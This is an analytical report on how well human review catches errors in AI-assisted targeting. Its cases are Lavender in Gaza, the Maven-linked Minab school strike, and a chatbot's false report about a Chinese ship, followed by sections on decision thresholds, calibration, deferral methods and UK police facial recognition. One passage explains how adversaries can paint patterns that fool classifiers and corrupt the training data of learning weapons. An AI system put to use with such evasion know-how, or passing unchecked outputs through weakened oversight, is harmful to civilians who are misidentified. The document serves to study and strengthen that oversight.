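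All of these crews had someone with the authority to hold fire. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, but in the extra time he received only more wrong reports from the same people. A short delay might have saved the Tornado, because the jet was about to change course. Delay helps when new evidence is on its way, and neither crew could tell whether it was. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. The Gettysburg case suggests that better training on the machine would not be enough, since a crew that thinks all its own jets have landed will have trouble recognising one in the air.

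The information the crews lacked was usually nearby. On Vincennes it was on a console in the same room. The Patriot crew near the Tornado lacked a set of codes and a proper link to a headquarters that could monitor more of the airspace. Gettysburg was escorting the carrier the jets were returning to, and someone aboard the carrier presumably knew they had not yet landed.

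## How well did human review work in AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran?

People who review a planned strike usually have more time than an air defence crew, so they can look for missing information. In three recent cases, they reportedly checked too little or very late. American reviewers approved a strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 150 people. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, which officials found when aircraft were already in the air. In Gaza, Israeli officers have described checks of about 20 seconds on people software had marked as militants, although the Israeli military disputes their account. Most of the public evidence on how these reviews worked comes from anonymous sources.

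### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the best-known account of Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence system, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, and at the system's peak there were about 37,000 such people.

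About two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, it marked about 3,700 wrongly.

The sample could not guarantee this, because the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative changed. One officer told +972 that the number of targets changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined an operative. When the definition was broad, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

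Lowering a threshold adds the least certain names. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 4% of them wrongly, for 800 errors, and a looser one marks 37,000, 10% of them wrongly, for 3,700 errors. The looser threshold adds 17,000 names and 2,900 errors, so about 17% of the added names are wrong. An officer who knows only the 10% average will trust those names too much.

The definition of a Hamas operative also affects what counts as an error. If the army counted a police officer as an operative, someone checking by hand would have scored Lavender as correct for marking the officer. The 10% figure measures how often Lavender disagreed with the army's label, so the share of marked people who were not lawful targets could have been higher.

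One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch some mistakes, since the armed groups' fighters are men. But an officer would have had to look at the intelligence itself to catch the others that +972 describes, such as flagging a man who shared a militant's name or was using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

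A more careful review would have been easy to justify. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the operator's veto in the earlier example helps when a wrong strike does more than 1.5 times as much harm as failing to carry out a correct one. According to +972's sources, the army was willing early in the war to kill 15 or 20 civilians to attack a junior militant, often at his home. If the target was not a militant, those deaths brought no military gain.

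The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

Later accounts also cast doubt on the claim that officers were a rubber stamp. Military lawyers must approve every target, and Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of reviews lasting seconds. Other accounts of Israeli practice describe a "target room" where lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review proposed targets. The 20 seconds may have been one officer's part of a longer process.

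But a longer process would help only if someone in it checked who the target was. A lawyer who weighs the expected civilian deaths against a militant's rank already assumes that the person is a militant. The military's denial also mostly concerns what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be partly right. However, they directly contradict each other on whether Lavender identifies people at all.

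In the Israeli experiment described earlier, personnel were warier of intelligence from an AI. This is some evidence against the rubber-stamp account, though the participants were not working through a list of thousands of names. The officers' testimony is credible evidence that cursory checks happened, because it is specific and some of it is against their own interest, but it is weak evidence of how common such checks were. The 90% figure comes from an internal sample that the army has not published, so outsiders cannot tell how the army chose the names or judged the answers.

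### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab heard that Tehran was being bombed. They phoned parents to collect their children, and some pupils were still waiting when missiles destroyed the building, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that fragments from the site appear to be from Tomahawk missiles, which Iran is not known to have.

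The fullest account of the error is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on officials who worked on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry and said they could share only part of what they knew. They described an accumulation of smaller mistakes rather than a single catastrophic decision.

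The first was an old label in the main US military intelligence database, which still listed the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The land had once been part of a Guard base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence divided it and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

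At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the main database, so the people who built target lists never saw the note. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, so the note is one of the better supported details, although the official could also be one of Bloomberg's sources.

The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. Even if an analyst correctly identified a school, it would therefore not affect targeting unless somebody entered the finding in the database.

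The New York Times reported in June that officials had chosen targets from seven-year-old satellite pictures in which the school did not appear, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image, because a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from space. The officials' picture may have been older or less detailed than the newspaper's sources believed, or it may have shown the changes but been examined by people who were not looking for a school.

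In late February, after talks with Iran had collapsed, the Trump administration asked for an overwhelming opening attack. The New Indian Express reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. A single board working around the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes per target. Several teams presumably divided the work, but each would still have had little time for a target that looked ordinary.

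Maven made this pace possible. In past conflicts, it had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check how well they suited the operation's objectives. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the school site into Maven with its old label, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

### The reviews that followed

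Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked intelligence agencies to vet them too, which was optional. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip this vetting before the first strikes of a new campaign. Vetting would have helped only if the agencies had looked beyond the main database, for example by taking a new satellite picture or searching the tool that held the 2019 note.

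Another possible safeguard was Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose staff map where civilians are around a target and propose ways to attack it that are less dangerous to them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most such units across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team's review was not mandatory but had become routine, yet nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning.

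Bloomberg could not establish whether the team would have caught the mistake. The team was probably the most promising of the missed chances, because its staff would have started by asking where the nearest children were. Answering that requires looking at a target's surroundings, and at Minab the children were in the target itself. An analyst confirming that a building belongs to the Guard can stop once the database lists it as the Guard's.

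The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the lists were out of date and that Hegseth's cuts had stopped the office's work on updating them. A reviewer who checked the Minab site against an outdated list could have become more confident without learning anything reliable about it.

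According to The New Indian Express, intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all helped review the target and remained highly confident throughout that it was military. Their errors were correlated because they all relied on the same record. A lawyer asked to approve an attack on a Guard naval facility would probably see little to object to. That approval would be sound if the building were a naval facility, but it would add no evidence that it was.

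According to The New Arab, however, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software included repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed these warnings for "expediency". If so, the failure was worse than a lost note, because the reviewers had a direct reason to look again.

Ignoring the warning about Minab was reckless if few of the 1,000 targets had one. If most did, staff could infer little from it about Minab in particular, and they may have learned to click past such warnings, as F-16 pilots learned to ignore their ground warnings. Widespread warnings are plausible, since American target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But they would have meant that the whole list was unreliable, so the right response would have been to delay the attack or strike fewer targets.

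A modest independent check might have identified the school, which Reuters found in a scan of Iranian business listings. If searching public maps and listings had taken five minutes per target, ten analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Not every school in Iran appears in such listings, and a listing can be wrong, but any listing that showed a school at a target would have been a good reason to order a new picture.

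### The dispute over Maven's role

Early reporting attributed the strike on a school in Iran to human error rather than AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote on 18 March that analysts had missed changes in satellite imagery and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, said that the base would have been a deliberate target, probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

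They also described the review that normally takes place in the last 24 to 48 hours before such a strike. Reviewers recheck the targets and, if anything looks odd, can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images in detail. Nobody could say whether that had happened at Minab. If reviewers saw only an outdated image, they had little reason to request the comparison that would have revealed the problem.

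Six months later, Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry described a larger role for AI. They said some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir denies that its software was at fault, but it has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

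Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know than Albergotti's, who were mostly explaining how American targeting usually works. Bloomberg's had taken part in the investigation of this strike, but nobody outside the government can compare their account with the report. Officials also have an interest in how blame is divided among commanders, analysts and a contractor.

The two accounts are partly compatible. In both, the error began when people failed to correct a record, and neither attributes it to Maven misidentifying a playground as a naval base. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That is plausible for a system that compares images or searches the internet. According to Bloomberg, some staff checked less because they believed they already had such a system.

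At Minab, staff apparently relied on Maven for a check that nobody had clearly assigned to it. That would be an error of omission, like those of Skitka's students, although the students' automated aid usually did alert them to events. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

CNN's report of bypassed warnings complicates this. If the software that warned about old intelligence was part of Maven, staff who expected Maven to flag such problems were right, and their mistake was to ignore its warnings. If it was a separate program, some staff may have dismissed its warning early on, while others later took the lack of a warning from Maven as a good sign. The New Arab does not name the program, so the public evidence does not show which is true.

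The technology does not deserve all the blame. The old label would have been just as wrong without Maven, and people ordered the huge first-day attack. But without software that could prepare target lists in minutes, planners would probably have had to attack fewer sites or start later, leaving more time per target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, also sees an older problem. He told reporters that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

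Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very probably right, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. That would rule out an autonomous attack, but it does not show whether that person had a real chance of noticing the mistake.

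### How many people died, and what remains unpublished

Most counts of the dead fall between 156 and 168. The most detailed breakdown came from the Minab prosecutor in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives it as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.

| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
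|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, on the day | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount | Not given | Associated Press |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including the unborn child | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 identified by name, at most 168 | 123 | Associated Press |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| A separate UN communication, July | At least 168, from information it had received | Not given | EconoTimes |
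| Iranian state media | 168 | Not given | Associated Press |

Airwars' count of 157 deaths is the best minimum, because the group spent months matching names to open sources. The New Arab, citing state media, gives a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, which is higher than every other count. The figure of 168 is probably the total number of dead, not the number of children.

The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active Guard missile base. The UN mission, which found reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime, concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. If so, the civilian deaths can't be explained by a strike aimed at something next door. Bloomberg also reported that the school site was on the list of recommended targets, so the reviewers seem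 to have approved the building that the missiles hit.

In October, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report on the school strike in Iran until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). The inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release. The elections have passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. On 17 November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still assessed the legality of the attack from the "available evidence".

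### The Chinese ship

A few weeks after the Minab strike, American forces nearly acted on a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring, and this time the error did not come from an old database. CNN first reported the incident in September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

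The false finding began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again, to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated the result as accurate. A commander would know to be careful with a chatbot's answer. But the standard format made the finding look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources, and the commanders could not see how little it had been checked.

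The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

Nobody has explained publicly what prompted the closer look. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts", but the other accounts mention only officials. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, though dangerously late. But if the closer look happened only because one person was suspicious, a similar report could get through next time. One of CNN's sources said that other false AI outputs had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence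 community, but those include only the errors that someone caught.

An earlier check would probably have done little harm, because a cargo ship moves slowly and the military could have followed it for some hours while someone read the manifest. Acting on the false report could have done much more harm, and one source said the report had "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, because a boarding need not lead to fighting, but the risk of a confrontation with China was serious enough to justify reading the original evidence before the aircraft took off.

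Many outlets reported this case, but they all relied on CNN and its four anonymous sources, so their agreement does not confirm it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the intelligence, did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

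### What the reviewers could see

| Case | What reviewers had in front of them | What would have exposed the error | Whether they looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A marked name and, by the officers' account, enough to tell whether the target was a man | The intelligence behind the mark, such as who was now using a phone | Often not, according to the officers; always, under the military's rules |
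| Minab | A database entry calling the site a Guard facility, and old imagery | A current image, the 2019 note or a public listing | Apparently not before the strike |
| Chinese ship | An intelligence report in the standard format | The cargo manifest and the signals intelligence | Yes, shortly before the boarding |

In each case, reviewers first saw a conclusion without the evidence they needed to test it. Officials stopped the boarding because they went back to that evidence. At Minab, each reviewer seems to have checked a different part of the strike plan but accepted the same label. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the check that reviewers made there would not reveal a mistaken identity.

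The number of cases also mattered. The Chinese ship was a single case, so a few officials could give it their full attention. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets, and a man whom Lavender wrongly marked was one of about 37,000 names. Nobody has published how many targets reviewers rejected in Gaza or Iran, or how many of those rejections were right, so nobody can calculate from public data how well review worked overall.

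The plan to board the ship also looked dangerous from the start. Anyone reading it could see that boarding a Chinese vessel might lead to a conflict, which was a reason to check the decision again. The attack on Minab looked routine, because the label that made the building a target gave reviewers no sign that children were inside. Reviewers who look most closely at strikes that seem risky will tend to miss this kind of error, because the mistaken label behind the strike also makes it look safe.

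## How sure must a system be before it is fielded or acted on?

The officers who checked Lavender's list saw only people whose scores had passed a threshold. Whoever set that threshold decided how much certainty was required, and therefore how many mistakes the officers would have to catch. Any system that people act on needs two thresholds. The operating threshold is the score at which someone acts on an output, and the fielding threshold is the performance a system must show in tests before anyone uses it.

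### The score at which to act

Suppose a system reports a probability p that an object is a real target. If the crew attacks, there is a 1 − p chance of a false positive, which does harm C_FP. If the crew holds fire, there is a chance p of a false negative, which does harm C_FN. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

or, rearranged,

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a missed one, the threshold for striking is 20/21, or about 95%, so refusing to strike a building can be right even when it is probably a command post. If missing an incoming missile is 10 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the threshold for firing is 1/11, or about 9%, so firing from a ship can be right even when the object is probably not a missile.

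The 9% threshold applies if a false alarm wastes only an interceptor, but when Patriot crews fired over Iraq in 2003, a false alarm could kill a pilot. If shooting down a friendly jet is half as bad as letting a missile through, the threshold rises to 33%. The flagged tracks in the earlier radar example were hostile only 19% of the time, so they no longer meet it.

The formula also covers only two choices, attacking or giving up, but a crew can often wait. Suppose a suspected launcher has a 96% chance of being real (p = 96%) and a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed launcher. If a missed launcher counts as a loss of 1, attacking now has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 and giving up has an expected loss of 0.96, so attacking is better. But if an hour of watching would settle the question, with a 10% chance that a real launcher drives off first, waiting has an expected loss of only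 0.96 × 0.1, or about 0.1. Under those conditions, an immediate attack makes sense only if p is above 99.5%.

The formula also requires p to be the probability that the people attacked are lawful targets. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), while US forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men, and a third man lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but an object detector does not estimate the probability that the people inside are lawful targets.

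### When a score is not a probability

Many systems give a score that looks like a probability but isn't one, and acting on it can do great harm. The experimental Air Force system, for example, reported 90% confidence but was right only about 25% of the time. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed one, the right threshold for attacking is 90%. A crew that attacked 100 targets with that score would expect 10 errors but make about 75. Counting a missed strike as one unit of harm, attacking all 100 would do about 675 units, compared with about 25 for attacking none.

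Developers can correct the scores if they have enough past outputs with known answers. They group the outputs by score, work out how often each group was right, and use that figure in place of the score. But a correction made in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose half the images in a test set show launchers, and 19 in 20 of those that score 95% really do. An image of a launcher is then 19 times as likely to get that score as an image of something else. In a region where only one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, the odds are 19 to 199, so the real chance is about 9%, although the screen would still display 95%.

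### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Under selective prediction, a system answers when it is confident and passes other cases to a person. The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of error is and how much burden a review adds. If the ratio is still 20 to 1, and a review is a fifth as bad as a missed target once the analyst's time and likely mistakes are included, review is worthwhile when p, the probability that the object is a target, is between 20% and 99%. Below 20% the system can dismiss the object, and above 99% a review does more harm than it prevents.

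This works only if the system has low confidence in most of the cases it gets wrong, because the reviewer never sees high-confidence errors. The old database entry at Minab would probably have produced such an error, since nothing about the target looked uncertain to the people using the entry.

Selective prediction also does not account for how accurate the person is. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, trains the system on a person's decisions as well as the right answers, so that it refers the cases on which the person is likely to do better. The system might keep a blurred image if it reads such images correctly 60% of the time and analysts do so 55% of the time, but refer a clearer one if its accuracy is 90% and theirs is 98%.

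Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* that the method treats the person as fixed, but reviewers are unlikely to stay the same. Once the machine takes the easy cases, they see only hard ones, and they may also get tired or move to other jobs. Some stop judging at all. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that one officer described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A system trained on that officer's careful decisions would keep referring cases to the officer after the careful review had stopped.

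Henrique and Santos propose a separate program that uses the situation and everyone's opinions to estimate the best answer and indicate whose opinion to trust in each case. On data from three earlier sets of human-AI decisions, following it would have raised the rewards by 10% to 38%. They have not yet tested how real users would respond. The program also learns from the result of each decision, so it suits medical diagnosis better than a strike whose target nobody inspects afterwards.

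Conformal prediction produces a set of labels guaranteed to include the true one at least a chosen percentage of the time, even when the model's scores are uncalibrated. Suppose developers want 95% coverage and have 999 past cases with known answers. For each case, they measure how badly the true label fitted, for example as 1 minus the score the model gave it. They sort these misfits from smallest to largest and use the 950th as the cutoff. For a new image, the system keeps every label whose misfit is no larger than the cutoff. If only "launcher" remains, the system gives that answer, and if "launcher" and "bus" both remain, a person decides.

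The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, which an enemy will try to prevent. It is also an average over all cases, so in the radar example a system that never listed "hostile" would easily exceed 95% coverage while missing every attacker. Developers can set a separate cut-off for hostile tracks, but this requires plenty of known hostile tracks. The 95% also does not apply separately to the cases with only one label left, which are the ones nobody reviews.

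All three methods need enough reviewers. If a system handles 5,000 targets a day and refers a tenth of them for a ten-minute review, the reviews take 83 hours of work a day. A commander without enough staff to do them will be tempted to count fewer cases as doubtful.

### What a clean test shows

Before a system is used, someone has to decide whether its error rate is low enough. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, since any higher rate would produce n trials without an error less than 5% of the time. Showing that a system makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 trials if one error occurs.

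Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and about 5,000 with them, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026). At 5,000 targets a day, that rate would mean five errors daily. To expect fewer than one error a month, the rate would have to be below 1 in 150,000, and demonstrating that would take about 450,000 trials without an error. No armed force is likely to run that many realistic trials of a targeting system. For heavily used systems, testing can rule out a bad product, but independent checks must be part of the justification for acting on individual outputs.

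The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand frames from one drone video are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because the same truck appears in the same light throughout. Test results from clear weather are weak evidence of how the system will perform in fog.

Enemies make the problem worse by adapting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it would do well in a massive offensive, with targets in the open. An enemy can also search for the cases a system gets wrong. If one paint pattern in 1,000 fools a classifier, a random test will find an error rate of about 0.1%. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, and the error rate in the field could approach 100%. Testers can look for such patterns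 first by trying to fool the system themselves, but finding some weaknesses doesn't put an upper bound on the error rate.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification loses much of its meaning for weapons that keep learning after deployment, because new data can change their behaviour and an enemy can corrupt the data. It gives no example of such a weapon in use. Ordinary software updates raise a milder form of the same problem. Even 3,000 trials of one version without a failure do not show that the next version meets the same bound. Rerunning the old tests will catch many new faults, provided developers have not tuned the update to pass them.

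### Maven's fielding threshold was a date

Project Maven began in April 2017, and Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wanted it in the field by the end of that year. The team met the deadline by sending software to Somalia to find objects in drone footage, but the special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. Manson explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off and distracted the analysts.

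The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. During a live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong.

There was a reasonable case for fielding such a poor system. An analyst who was already watching the video could easily ignore a false box, and one useful detection might save a soldier. The developers also learned things in Somalia that they could not have learned in a laboratory. The same error rate would be indefensible in software whose output went straight to a weapon. Whoever sets a fielding threshold therefore has to specify the job as well as the system, and someone must reassess the system when its job changes.

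Maven's job has changed a great deal, so the accuracy figures given earlier (about 60%, against 84% for human analysts) are a poor guide to the current system. They date from 2024 or earlier and measure only how well it identified objects. Maven may now be much better at that task, and it also does others. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), about twice the figure Congress heard in May.

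A system's popularity is some evidence that users find it helpful, but users seldom learn which of its outputs were wrong. SoylentNews reproduces remarks by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. Commanders would need to know how often those reports are wrong in the conditions they face, because no analyst would have checked them first. The same article cites a Brennan Center finding that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office, which makes it harder to measure error rates.

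### Police facial recognition in Britain

Public data on police facial recognition is far better than on any targeting system. British police use the technology to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and software from Cognitec returns the most similar faces. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at each possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting on it.

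The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in a gallery of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for people who did not. When the person was in the gallery, the best match was correct in all but three searches. But software that always returns its best match will also return one when the person isn't in the gallery. To prevent this, a threshold hides matches below a certain score.

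| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

(The false match columns give the share of searches for people outside the gallery that returned someone anyway.)

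Each step down the table finds fewer additional people and adds more false matches than the last. Suppose the person is in the gallery in half of 1,000 searches. Moving from 0.90 to 0.85 finds about 27 more people and adds one search with a false match. Moving from 0.85 to 0.80 finds eight more and adds about 12 searches with false matches. Moving to 0.75 finds only two or three more and adds 52 such searches. That last step is worthwhile only if missing a suspect is about 21 times as bad as returning an innocent person's photograph.

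At 0.90, the test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300. That bound treats the searches as independent. The pictures came from only 401 people, and a person who resembles someone in the gallery in one photograph probably does in the next. Counting each person as a single trial raises the bound to about 1 in 134. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike.

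#### The reversed threshold

In September 2024 police chiefs learned from an earlier laboratory review that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold, then reversed the decision the next month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. But according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a November 2026 inspection found that both changes were made in November 2024.

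The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is 10,500 fewer searches with a lead each month. This seems at odds with the laboratory's test, in which even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. Most of the lost leads may have been false. Or blurred CCTV pictures of the right person may score lower than the mostly good photographs in the test, in which case the higher threshold hid real suspects too. The laboratory warns that forces may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images.

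Both explanations are probably partly true, since the inspectors found that false positives and successful matches had both fallen. The decision depended on how many of each there were, which can't be determined from a count of leads. The forces would also have struggled to supply those numbers, because the inspectors found that forces generally could not show that facial recognition had improved their performance.

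Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in force. But the Home Office's summary gives a rate of over 99% for finding the right person "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's table, the rate reaches that level only at a threshold of about 0.80 or below. If the summary refers to the same tests, police are using a threshold at which about 10% or more of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned a false match.

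Wilding and Boffey report that Black women faced almost 100 times as many false positives as white women at certain settings. That matches the results at 0.80, though the ratio is rough because the figure for white women is a rounded 0.1%. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but far more Black women's searches return the wrong person, so a falling ratio can hide growing harm. The risk falls on people in the database who look like the woman in the submitted picture, most of whom belong to the same group as her. As the laboratory notes, she is not the one at risk.

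The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. If they reject nearly all the false ones, a low threshold mostly just adds to their work. The evidence that they do so is mixed. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the police chiefs' documents. A year later, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number of searches, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. In a Home Office survey of database users, about a third did not know that a match does not count as evidence of identification.

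The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, and says police can use it at settings that produce no significant demographic differences. The new algorithm will need its own threshold, because scores from different algorithms are not comparable.

### Who sets the costs?

The threshold formula expresses a judgment about harm as a number, and the people who make that judgment seldom bear all of the harm. A police force notices at once when it loses leads, but a person whose photograph wrongly appears in a search may never find out, and cannot complain about a threshold that is secret. Unsurprisingly, the complaints in 2024 came from forces, and the threshold went back down within weeks. The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not object at the time because it did not know about the bias. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory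 facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the problem only the week before.

Responsibility was also divided. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones said her department provided the system, while the forces used it and had to satisfy themselves that they were meeting their equality duties (Jones (2025), in *Police*, a parliamentary answer). But all forces shared one national setting, so a force that wanted fewer false matches would have had to persuade the others.

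More information is public about live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Home Office's table for *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives the threshold, 0.64, and the number of wrong alerts for each deployment. But police can lower their threshold without a judge's approval, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

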